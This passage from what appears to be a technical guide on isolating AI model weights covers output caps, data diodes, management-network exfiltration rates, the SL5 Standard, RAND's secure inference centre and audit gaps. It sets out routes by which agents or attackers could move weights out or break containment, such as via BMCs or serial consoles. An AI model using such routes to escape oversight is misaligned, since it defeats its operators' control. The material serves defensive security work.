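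Rinberg and colleagues also suggested a layered system in which a small model writes the text and a large one sends out only ten yes-or-no answers to the small model's questions. In their control experiment, much of the benefit seems to have come from the small model checking its own work. On school mathematics problems that the small model had failed and the large one could solve, the small model corrected 23% with the large model's answers and 19% when it answered its own questions. On competition mathematics, it did better alone, correcting 11% against 7%. The large model was also given the correct solutions, which it wouldn't have in normal use.

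Rinberg and colleagues warned that compression also helps the attacker. Stolen documents and source code are also text, so they may shrink about as much as the legitimate output. If the operator lowers the cap to a tenth and the attacker compresses a document to a tenth of its size, the document leaves as quickly as before. A lower cap therefore protects the weights much more than it protects written secrets. The operator should count the data after compression, on a machine that the agents can't control.

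## Removing, making one-way or capping what remains

Compression makes a tight cap on the approved outputs practical, but it does nothing about the management network, the cooling gateway or any other connection still on the reviewer's list. The operator has four choices for each of these connections, listed from strongest to weakest.

| Choice | What it stops | Cost in routine maintenance | Cost when something fails |
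|---|---|---|---|
| Remove it | Everything on that path | Staff carry updates and readings by hand | Somebody has to go to the machine |
| Make it one-way | Everything in the blocked direction | Extra equipment on both sides, and no automatic resending | Engineers can see the fault or send a fix, but not both |
| Cap its rate in hardware | Large transfers out | Big files wait or travel by drive | Crash reports may be too large to send |
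| Monitor it | Nothing, until somebody responds | Staff have to read alerts at all hours | Almost none |

Removal comes first because an interface that has been removed can't be misconfigured. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, running without their cyber safeguards for testing, got into real computer systems. The models had reached the internet because of a misconfiguration in another company's test environment.

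The inconvenience of removing a connection depends mostly on how far staff are from the equipment. Restarting a server by hand takes a few minutes when they work next door, but it could take half a day at an unstaffed site. Removal can also backfire if people still need the connection, because they may use personal drives or phones instead. The operator should agree on a replacement with the maintenance staff before disconnecting anything.

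### How a data diode works

An optical data diode sends data over a single fibre, with a light source at one end and a light sensor at the other. The receiving side has no light source and the sending side has no sensor, so even an attacker who controls the software on both sides can't send anything back over the fibre. A firewall rule that allows only outgoing connections doesn't guarantee this.

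Most network software relies on replies. TCP, the protocol behind most web pages and file transfers, stops sending if the other side doesn't acknowledge the data. The operator therefore puts a small computer on each side of the diode. The sending-side computer accepts the data, acknowledges it and passes it across. The receiving-side computer puts the files back together and delivers them.

The sending side receives no signal showing whether a message arrived. Numbering the messages makes gaps detectable at the receiving side, and sending important files several times makes a loss less likely. If every copy fails, someone has to phone to ask for another.

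A diode makes remote repair impossible, because an engineer has to both type commands and see the results. It can also interfere with monitoring. Many building controllers report a temperature only in response to a request from another machine, so that machine has to be on the controller's side of the diode.

The right direction for a diode depends on the threat. An inward diode brings in updates and data and gives the weights no way out, but it also lets in a malicious update or a command to shut down the pumps. One-way links block attacks that need a return path, as the diode vendor OPSWAT says, but Stuxnet didn't need one. The receiving computer should check each file's digital signature before any other program opens the file, although this won't help if an attacker has compromised the supplier that signed it.

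An outward diode sends out logs and readings and blocks incoming commands to the equipment. It can also carry out anything the sending computer can read. At 1 Gbit/s, it could send out a 1-terabyte model in a little over two hours, so it also needs a rate cap.

Some operators install one diode in each direction. An attacker may be able to send commands through one and collect the results from the other, so the reviewer should record the pair as a single two-way connection unless the equipment between them strictly limits what can pass.

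### Setting a cap in hardware

A connection that has to let data out can have a cap on how much it sends. Rinberg and colleagues noted that a cap limits how much a thief can take, whatever the method of attack. The cap should be enforced in hardware, because an intruder who takes over a router can change a limit set in its software.

The position of the cap matters too. A service that handles images as well as text sends out much more data than a text model alone, so a cap at the service's outer boundary has to be loose. Brown and colleagues suggested physically separating the language model's servers from the machines that assemble the final output, so that the operator can limit the link between them to the data rate the text requires.

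In their work on checking outputs, Rinberg and colleagues also recommended that every message leaving the model's server match an incoming request. This prevents an intruder on the server from sending data unprompted. An agent could still hide data in the answer to a legitimate request, so each answer also needs a size limit.

### A worked example

Suppose the example room holds a 1-terabyte model with a trillion parameters, and the operator wants a theft over the network to take at least two years. The cap has to allow for the smallest useful copy of the model, not the file on the server. If the 1.15 bits per parameter that Brown and colleagues reached on a small model also works on this one, the calculation is:

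1 trillion × 1.15 / 8 = 144 gigabytes

144 gigabytes / 730 days = 197 megabytes a day

The operator rounds this down to 190 megabytes a day. The team's agents write 5 gigabytes a week, or 1 gigabyte on each of five working days. Compressing each day's output with a small language model reduces it to 18% of its size, or 180 megabytes, which leaves 10 megabytes a day for everything else. Without compression, the team would send out about 520 gigabytes in two years, more than three times the smallest useful copy. No cap could then let the team work normally and still make stealing a copy take two years.

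Ten megabytes a day is enough for monitoring if the operator is careful. If each of the twelve servers sends 100 readings of 8 bytes every minute, the total is about 14 megabytes a day, which is too much. Sending them every five minutes reduces the total to less than 3 megabytes.

Either a slow link or a daily allowance can enforce the cap. Spread evenly over a day, 190 megabytes is 17.6 kbit/s. A link that physically can't run faster than that is hard to tamper with, but a 10-megabyte report takes an hour and a quarter to leave. A daily allowance on a faster link would let the same report out in about a second, but a device then has to count the data sent and keep that count through a power cut. Otherwise an intruder could reset the count by switching the device off and on.

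An old serial line could serve as the cap. At 19,200 bit/s it carries at most 166 megabytes a day, slightly less than the team needs. The speed would have to be fixed in hardware, because software could otherwise raise it to 115,200 bit/s, which would allow nearly a gigabyte a day.

Suppose the operator has left the servers' management network connected to the company's operations centre, and nobody counted it because it normally carries only status readings. Data may reach a server's baseboard management controller (BMC) much more slowly than the 1 Gbit/s of its network port, so the table also includes an assumed rate of 1 Mbit/s per server.

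| Path out | Rate | Time for the 144-gigabyte copy |
|---|---|---|
| Approved outputs, using the whole cap | 17.6 kbit/s | About 2 years 1 month |
| Management network, one server | 1 Mbit/s | About 13 days |
| Management network, all twelve servers | 12 Mbit/s | About 27 hours |
| Management network at full port speed | 1 Gbit/s | About 19 minutes |

An attacker would need control of a server or its BMC, and a machine at the far end to collect the data, but could then bypass the cap over the management network even at the slowest of these rates. MIRI similarly noted that network taps, devices that would let treaty inspectors watch a data centre's traffic, have to intercept all or almost all of the communication to be effective.

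Capping the management link would slow the theft but still let commands in from the operations centre. Ending the management network in the guarded room next door would be better. If the operations centre needs the temperature readings, the operator can send them through an outward diode and count them towards the 190 megabytes.

### The SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed public design that combines these measures. The SL5 Task Force, which Thiergart co-leads, published it in March 2026 as a preliminary draft, version 0.1. The web edition (SL5 Task Force, 2026), updated on 4 June, kept the same version number.

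The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The task force wants AI developers to be able to reach Security Level 5 by 2028 or 2029, so it began with things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips.

Under the standard, Red Zones are hardened areas where staff may store or process protected information. Black Zones have no network path to that information, although they can be in the same building as a Red Zone. All equipment in the protected network, which the standard calls the SL5 Network, must be in Red Zones.

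Under the standard, this network counts as air-gapped because it has no connection to outside networks. It can still join sites in different cities over encrypted links, each with at least two encryption devices in series from different suppliers. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether anyone can secure such long-distance links against the most capable states.

This network contains Weight Enclaves, which hold the systems with direct access to the weights. Each enclave has to be in a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Only tested and signed code can run in an enclave, and staff can't write and run code there interactively. AI agents run their research experiments outside the enclaves, in confined environments with limited privileges, so an agent that breaks out of its experiment would still be outside the enclaves.

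A hardware cap limits everything that leaves an enclave. Thiergart and colleagues want it to prevent theft of the weights "even if attempts go undetected", which is more ambitious than Anthropic's goal of slowing a thief down until somebody notices. Like Greenblatt's upload limit, the cap works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs. The standard requires other controls where they aren't. In the worked example, the room meets this size condition only after compression.

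The standard suggests several ways to reduce the output. The operator can move systems that need a lot of data into the enclave, combine results before they leave, or remove the model's intermediate reasoning. The model can also send out only a plan for an experiment, while a less capable model outside does the detailed work.

Version 0.1 doesn't give a value for the cap. Operators have to calculate one from the size of the model and the attackers they expect, and Thiergart and colleagues list the specific thresholds among their open questions. Two operators could follow the draft and choose caps that differ by a factor of a hundred, so the reviewer needs to see the cap and the calculation behind it.

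Transfers too large for the cap have to travel on encrypted physical media. The key is small enough to fit under any practical cap, so the operator has to protect it separately and should never send it with the drive.

This rule causes the most trouble for training one model across several sites, because the sites must keep exchanging updates to the model's parameters. At one byte per parameter, a single exchange for the example's trillion-parameter model would take more than 14 years under the cap of 190 megabytes a day. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that such training may be infeasible. They mention one speculative alternative, in which the sites do reinforcement learning separately and exchange their updates once a day on physical media.

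Maintenance also becomes slower. Only staff with the highest of five clearance levels may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Visiting engineers need a continuous escort. The encryption devices must fail closed, so a single broken device cuts off the link between two sites. The draft also leaves open how to provide backups for these devices.

### RAND's secure inference data centre

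RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a facility that would run finished models but not train them, so the difficulty with distributed training doesn't arise. The design divides the facility into strictly separated partitions and uses data diodes to enforce one-way flows. Its purpose-built components have as few features as possible.

RAND also relies on formal methods, in which engineers prove mathematically that a design has certain properties. A proof can cover all possible inputs, while ordinary testing can try only some of them. Formal methods suit the software and circuits that pass data between partitions, because a small component with few features is much easier to prove correct than a complete server. But a proof applies only to the design, so it doesn't rule out a hidden transmitter in a delivered part or a modem that a supplier added later.

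RAND says operators could build such a facility today with proven technologies, whereas in 2024 it judged that Security Level 5 was not yet achievable. It also recommends starting detailed design and prototyping, so its claim is about the available technology, not a working facility.

RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. It recommends such facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The fixed software would probably be a serious obstacle for a company that releases a new model every few months.

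The same limits affect repairs. When a supplier announces a security flaw, the operator of a facility with fixed software may have to choose between running with the flaw and verifying part of the system again. When a chip fails, the repair has to wait for someone with permission to enter. An operator should therefore write down, before building such a facility, who can approve a patch, who can open a server and who holds the keys to its debug ports.

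### What Anthropic has put in place

Anthropic announced its first limits on outgoing data in May 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes them as more experimental than the company's other new measures, many of which follow established practice. To set the limits, Anthropic had to work out how data was leaving its internal systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to intrusions. An operator could get the same benefit even before its cap is tight enough to stop anyone from taking data out.

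Anthropic was still reducing exceptions to its security controls and ways around them. It also said this level of protection didn't cover state attackers or sophisticated insiders, so its 2025 limits shouldn't count as evidence of security against either group. The company explained why it set the limits but didn't publish the rates.

The 2025 document also raised the possibility that Anthropic would eventually have to keep its weights on air-gapped networks. The company later included a mock secure research environment in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it updates during the year. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that after its first discussions, it was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive.

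By 19 October, Anthropic had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security practices. It ran workloads in the prototype to measure how much productivity they would lose, and gave less attention to equally strict physical security. It had also listed the controls it would need and begun adding them to its production systems, and it planned to run models in isolated environments in the near future. Anthropic gave no figure for the lost productivity, though other operators would find one very useful.

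Anthropic also built a prototype that checks whether its production systems' answers come from a specific set of model weights. The company now digitally signs all internal token traffic, the units of text going into and out of its models. The signing has already caught one rare, harmless fault. This monitoring could reveal a server that tampers with answers, but it wouldn't slow a thief down.

Security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 Standard. The document says that being listed as a contributor doesn't necessarily imply endorsement, so their involvement isn't evidence that either company follows the standard.

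### Paying for it in maintenance

The drawbacks are easiest to see after a failure. Suppose a server in the example room crashes and its supplier asks for a 20-gigabyte crash report. With only 10 megabytes a day to spare, sending the report would take about five and a half years. The supplier's engineer can instead come to the room, or the operator can send the report out on an encrypted drive. Somebody has to check the report before it leaves, because it may include the contents of the server's memory, possibly with an encryption key.

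During a long outage, managers will want to lift the cap or reconnect the management network. An attacker could exploit this by causing a failure and waiting for the connection to come back. The operator should therefore decide in advance who can approve an exception, how long it lasts and who disconnects the link afterwards. Regularly practising recovery with only the people and tools on site will reduce the need for exceptions.

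Isolation can also affect people who never enter the isolated facility. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warned that protecting algorithmic insights from highly capable states could require restrictions on remote work, travel and communication, and that some measures might take years to prepare. They left it to each organisation to decide which insights justify these measures.

For the example room, the reviewer could reasonably recommend these choices:

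| Connection | Choice | What the operator gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Management network | End it in the guarded room next door | Help from the operations centre |
| Serial consoles | Use them only from the same guarded room | The supplier's four-hour response |
| Debug ports | Lock them | Quick diagnosis of failed chips |
| Power and cooling controls | Send readings out through a diode and change settings on site | Remote adjustments by the cooling supplier |
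| Removable media | Bring files in only, after signature checks, with approved exceptions on encrypted drives | Easy export of large files |
| Approved outputs | Cap them in hardware at 180 megabytes a day, and monitor them | Large images and datasets |

The cap on approved outputs leaves the other 10 megabytes for the cooling readings and the room's logs, which can share the outward diode. People next door still send questions and documents to the agents, so the approved outputs remain part of a two-way connection that the operator has to monitor.

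The operator should test each measure before relying on it. On the capped connection, staff can try to send a harmless file larger than the daily allowance, then check how much arrived and whether anyone received an alert. For the diode, they can connect test equipment to the outside end and try to send a message in.

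## Assessing the result against security standards

After these tests, an outside assessor can compare the room with published security standards. A customer or government may require this comparison, and it can also reveal things the reviewer forgot. But most standards mainly cover ordinary networks. Whether a rule applies to a serial line or a debug port often depends on how the standard defines its terms, or on a blank that the operator fills in.

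### The Orange Book's thresholds

The Orange Book gives limits for covert channels in bits per second, while later standards mostly let the operator set the limits. The Department of Defense (1985) issued it to replace a 1983 version. It set grades for computers that held data at several levels of secrecy. On such a computer, a program with access to secret files might pass their contents through a covert channel to a program without that access.

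One of its chapters, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, describes two ways this could happen. In a storage channel, one program writes something that another can read. In a timing channel, one program changes how quickly the system responds to another. The last three columns of the table apply the chapter's thresholds to assets from the example room.

| Threshold | What it means | 256-bit key | 30-kilobyte document | 144-gigabyte copy of the model |
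|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bit/s | Anything faster is "high" | 2.6 seconds | 40 minutes | About 365 years |
| 1 bit/s | Anything slower is acceptable in most settings | About 4 minutes | Just under 3 days | About 36,500 years |
| 1 bit in 10 seconds | The system should be able to audit anything faster | About 43 minutes | About 4 weeks | About 365,000 years |

The first threshold was based on the terminals of the time, many of which ran at about 100 bit/s. It seemed wrong to call a computer secure if it could leak data as fast as a common device displayed it. The second threshold was a compromise, because slowing a covert channel further often slows the system for legitimate users too.

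These limits are far stricter than protecting the weights requires, but a channel just under the lowest limit could leak a key without anyone having to audit it. MIRI's tolerance of a few kilobits per second is at least ten times the Orange Book's "high" rate. A console line that a program misuses also fits the definition of a covert channel, and even at 9,600 bit/s it carries 77 times the "high" rate.

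*A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (National Computer Security Center, 1993) gave vendors and evaluators more detailed advice, some of which went beyond the Orange Book. The Defense Department withdrew the Orange Book in 2002, so an operator can compare results with its thresholds but can't certify a room against them.

### Five NIST controls

Most current US standards build on NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue usually called SP 800-53. NIST last revised it in August 2025, mainly to improve how organisations handle software updates and patches. NIST's companion document, *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations*, selects a set of controls, called a baseline, for each level of impact a system failure could have (low, moderate or high). Operators are supposed to adapt the baseline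 to their system.

Five of the controls bear directly on slow and legacy interfaces. The last column shows whether version 0.1 of the SL5 Standard selects them.

| Control | What it requires | NIST baselines | SL5 version 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC-31, covert channel analysis | Look for covert channels and estimate their highest rate | None | No |
| SC-41, port and device access | Disable or remove the ports and devices that the operator lists | None | No |
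| MA-4, nonlocal maintenance | Approve, authenticate, record and end remote maintenance sessions | Low, moderate and high | No |
| PE-19, information leakage | Protect against leaks through electromagnetic signals | None | Yes, through PE-19(1) |
| SC-7(10), prevent exfiltration | Prevent exfiltration and test for it | None | Yes |

An operator can therefore meet NIST's high baseline without looking for covert channels, closing a port, measuring a radio signal or trying to send a file out. NIST leaves each operator to decide whether the system needs these controls.

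SC-31 has three optional additions: testing some of the channels to see whether they are exploitable, reducing the channels' data rates to values the operator chooses, and measuring those rates in the live system. NIST explains that rates measured in a laboratory can differ significantly from those in real use. For example, when researchers repeated an earlier radio attack in an ordinary office, they got far more errors. Like Moskowitz and Kang, NIST accepts that operators usually can't eliminate covert channels without a significant loss of performance.

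In NIST SP 800-53, control SC-31 covers storage and timing channels "within the system", while PE-19 covers only electromagnetic signals. Ultrasound and heat don't clearly fall under either control, so an assessor who wants them checked should ask for that explicitly.

SC-41 requires the operator to specify which ports to disable or remove, and on which systems. NIST gives USB, Thunderbolt, FireWire and disc drives as examples but doesn't mention serial consoles or JTAG. An operator could list only USB ports, disable them all and satisfy the control while leaving every serial console open. NIST calls physical removal the stronger option, so an assessor has good grounds to question a port that the operator has only disabled in software.

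MA-4 is the most useful of the five for consoles and management controllers. It covers maintenance over any network, including an internal one, so it applies to staff who use a console server in the next room. It doesn't cover an engineer who plugs a laptop directly into a serial port, which counts as local maintenance. The high baseline also requires the machine used for remote maintenance to be about as secure as the system it services, unless the component is first removed and its data erased. A supplier's ordinary laptop probably wouldn't be secure enough.

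The title of SC-37, "Out-of-Band Channels", makes it easy to misread. It requires operators to use a separate path, such as a courier or a physically separate network, to deliver keys, security updates and similar items. NIST reasons that a break-in on the main network won't affect the separate path. That may be true of a courier, but a management network connects to the BMC in every server. An operator who cites SC-37 to show that the management path is separate still needs to show that it is secure.

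### Industrial rules and routable connections

NIST's guide to OT security, SP 800-82, adapts the baselines for industrial equipment. CSF Tools' *SC-31* page shows that covert channel analysis is missing from all three of its baselines. The guide does add SC-41 to all three, because industrial equipment usually has a fixed job and its owner can work out in advance which ports it needs. The same reasoning applies to a cooling controller or a server that runs only one model, so an operator of an isolated AI system could reasonably adopt SC-41 too.

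IEC 62443, an international series of standards for industrial control systems, divides equipment into zones and calls the communication paths between them conduits. A conduit can be a serial cable, so the operator must assess the cable's risks as it would a network link's. Part 4-2, which covers individual components, requires devices at the second of its four security levels and above to protect diagnostic and test interfaces, such as JTAG debug ports, against unauthorised use. From the third level, devices must also monitor attempts to use these interfaces. These levels are unrelated to RAND's. Makers of AI servers rarely certify their products under this standard, but a buyer can copy these requirements into a purchase contract.

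NERC's CIP rules for the North American grid depend much more on the type of connection. The more important control equipment must sit inside an electronic security perimeter, with controlled entry points, if it uses a routable protocol. Messages in a routable protocol carry addresses that let other networks forward them, as internet traffic does. Equipment with only serial connections doesn't need a perimeter. Several other requirements for medium-impact systems apply only if somebody outside the perimeter can reach those systems through a routable protocol.

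Serial equipment still has some protection. Owners must authenticate dial-up connections where the equipment allows it. For high-impact systems, and for medium-impact systems at control centres, they must also guard against the use of unnecessary physical ports, including ports for console commands. That duty doesn't extend to medium-impact substations, although substations often have a lot of serial equipment.

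Recent changes have mostly kept the distinction between routable and non-routable connections. Since 1 April 2026, owners of low-impact sites have needed ways to detect and disable suppliers' remote access, but only where it uses a routable protocol. In June 2025, the US energy regulator FERC approved a new standard for monitoring traffic inside the perimeter. It covers medium-impact systems only if they have routable connections to the outside.

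The distinction makes sense for a bare serial line, but utilities and auditors have disagreed about whether equipment behind a converter counts as routable. NERC has drafted revised definitions that count a session as remote access even if a converter turns it into serial traffic on the way. In September 2025, FERC proposed approving them.

NERC CIP doesn't apply to AI data centres as such, so an operator can adopt its port rule without the routable test. Equipment with an approved serial link may also have a network connection, as the Polish wind farm's router did, so an assessor should check the equipment at the far end of every serial line.

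### Rules for rooms that hold classified material

US intelligence agencies build their most secure rooms to Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705). The SL5 Standard (Thiergart et al.) adopts parts of it for its Red Zones. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, and any opening for air, power or fire suppression must leave that barrier intact. Alarms must cover every entry point and detect movement inside. Guards have 5 minutes to respond if secret material is out in the open, or 15 if it is locked in approved containers. A server that is running a model can't go into a safe, so the 5-minute limit seems right for an AI room.

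The directive's technical specifications are stricter about cables than any of the NIST controls above. As far as possible, communications cables should enter through one opening where staff can inspect them. The operator must account for every cable from that point and record its exact use on a label or in a log. Staff must remove unused wires, or strip, bundle and ground them if removal isn't feasible. Under these rules, the operator in the earlier example would have had to explain the thin cable that ran from the console server to an antenna.

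The specifications also cover building controls. The operator must declare the power, lighting and environmental control systems inside the room and every outside connection to the systems that serve it, including those for remote monitoring. Emergency announcement systems with parts on both sides of the wall must be electronically isolated close to where they cross it. Alarm signals need a protected line once they leave the secure area.

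An operator of an isolated AI system could adopt nearly all of this cheaply, since labels and declarations cost much less than shielding. But declaring a connection doesn't make it safe, and the cable rules don't limit how much data an approved cable may carry. A cooling gateway with one correctly labelled cable could still have hundreds of devices behind it.

The SL5 Standard requires Weight Enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone to travel through hardened conduit with alarms, even if it is encrypted. Ordinary US cable rules require this only for unencrypted traffic.

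### What the AI documents cover

Version 0.1 of the SL5 Standard is an overlay, a set of changes and additions to SP 800-53. It covers ten of the catalogue's control families, but not maintenance. Its other rules fill some of the gap. The ban on outside network connections would exclude a supplier's support tunnel, and the requirement that staff physically remove or disable wireless functions in Red Zones covers modems and undocumented radios. The draft also selects SC-7(10) but doesn't set how often the operator must run exfiltration tests, so an operator who tested once every five years could claim to comply.

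A control missing from the overlay is not necessarily a mistake, because Thiergart and colleagues call the overlay partial and say that most controls from existing high-security baselines are also necessary. They plan to build on Impact Level 6, which draws on the high baseline of FedRAMP, the US government's approval scheme for cloud services. Impact Level 6 also draws on CNSSI 1253, the set of controls for national security systems in CNSS's *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022).

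NIST's high baseline would supply MA-4, but not SC-31 or SC-41, so one of the other layers would have to add those. Thiergart and colleagues also cite the 2014 edition of CNSSI 1253, although only the 2022 edition matches the current catalogue. An assessor should ask for the final list of selected controls, with the edition of each source, because they can't tell from "built on Impact Level 6" whether anyone has to look for covert channels.

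The draft leaves two other relevant matters for later. It has no measures specifically against misaligned AI, although it says that defences against states overlap heavily with such measures. The assessor therefore has to add the case of an agent that reaches a BMC from its own server. The draft also lists as an open question how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression shared between separate Red Zones.

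The Foundation for American Innovation compared widely used security standards with the needs of data centres that train frontier models for a single owner. It concluded that the standards work well in their intended settings, but not for AI training. For example, data centre standards rarely cover emissions adequately outside classified settings. The Foundation advises operators to treat the management network as Tier-0, harden access to BMCs, monitor them where possible and check their firmware suppliers.

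The foundation recommends starting from NIST's high baseline and documenting where AI equipment needs more. This is practical because many assessors already know the baseline. But an operator who follows this advice has to add four of the five controls in the table above, and is unlikely to do so without a reason to think about slow interfaces.

Guo and Tomlinson give baseboard management controllers their own section in NIST's July 2026 draft, SP 800-239. They warn of stolen passwords, remote access through insecure interfaces and attacks that move from the controller to the server. Their proposed solutions are more general, such as hardware that checks firmware before it runs. The draft analyses threats to prepare for later guidelines, so an operator can't yet be certified against it. It covers only the computing environment and leaves the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply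 chain and personnel to a separate effort, though it notes that an attack on power or cooling could shut the data centre down.

NIST is also writing AI overlays for SP 800-53, and renamed the overlays in October 2026. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned subjects, including AI agents and AI developers, and mentions model weights among the components to protect. So far NIST has released a concept paper and an annotated outline for one of the five.

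The AI documents do not yet adequately cover building controls. Until NIST publishes its separate work, an operator can combine the operational technology (OT) baselines in SP 800-82 with ICD 705's rules on outside connections.

### Evidence to ask for

In this table, an asterisk marks a control that is in none of NIST's three baselines, so the operator has to add it. The evidence is what an assessor should see in person or receive as a dated record.

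| Interface | Controls that apply | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Management network and BMCs | MA-4; SC-7(21), which isolates components (high baseline only) | A failed attempt to connect to an outside address, with the alert it caused; a check of each BMC's port setting and firmware |
| Serial consoles | MA-4 if staff reach them over a network; SC-41* if the operator lists them | Every console opened in front of the assessor, and session logs stored on another machine |
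| Debug ports | SC-41* if the operator lists them; IEC 62443-4-2 if the purchase contract requires it | A signed report of the lock status after the latest repair, or the maker's statement recorded as such |
| Modems and hidden radios | MA-4; SI-4(14), which detects unauthorised wireless devices (high baseline only) | SIM bills, the maker's list of radios and the results of a radio survey |
| Power, cooling, fire and door controls | SP 800-82's OT baselines; ICD 705's rules on outside connections | A list of everything behind each gateway, and a test command from outside that fails |
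| Removable media | MP-7, which restricts media use (all baselines); SC-41* | The record of drives in and out, and an unapproved drive that a server rejects |
| Approved outputs | SC-7(10)*; SC-31* | The size of a test file, how much of it got out and how long the alert took |
| Unintended physical channels | PE-19*; SC-31* | Signal measurements at each frequency, with the doors shut and equipment running |

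An operator may reasonably object to sending test commands to a cooling controller, because this could disrupt a working system. The assessor can wait for planned maintenance or use an identical spare. The risk of disruption is a weak reason to refuse to open the consoles, because opening them takes a few minutes and changes nothing.

### Why passing an audit does not prove isolation

An audit checks a defined system against a defined set of controls, and the operator has a lot of influence over both. If the operator draws the boundary around the servers, the landlord's cooling gateway is outside it. An assessor who worked only from the operator's diagram would have missed the example room's modem and could have passed the room.

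The blanks in the controls have a similar effect. One operator can satisfy SC-31(2) by reducing covert channels to 1 bit/s, and another by reducing them to 1 Mbit/s. Their certificates may look the same, although the second operator's limit would let the 144-gigabyte copy out in about 13 days.

Assessors also work from samples. Three of the 16 consoles in the example room let anyone in without a password. If an assessor had picked five of the 16 at random, the chance of missing all three would have been

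(13 × 12 × 11 × 10 × 9) / (16 × 15 × 14 × 13 × 12) ≈ 0.29

With eight consoles the chance falls to 10%, and with all 16 it is zero. Sampling makes sense in a cluster of 2,000 identical servers, but a small room has so few interfaces that the assessor can test them all.

A result also goes out of date. Guo and Tomlinson note that traditional audits rely on snapshots, and they call for automatic, continuous logging because AI systems change often. Logging would reveal a new connection only if its traffic passed through something the operator monitors. A cellular modem that a contractor installed the day after the audit would bypass that monitoring, so the operator still has to repeat the physical inspection after every change.

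A government official accredits a room under ICD 705, while the SL5 draft lets the company's own chief security officer or site security manager do it. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance. A company with good security staff may learn little from an outsider who reads the same documents, but an outsider has less reason to accept a questionable exception to the requirements.

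Even an independent and thorough assessor can test only for channels that somebody has thought of. The assessor should therefore report where the boundary was, which values the operator chose, and which interfaces the assessor tested in person and on what date. If the report gives only the name of the standard and the word "compliant", the reviewer should ask for the working papers.
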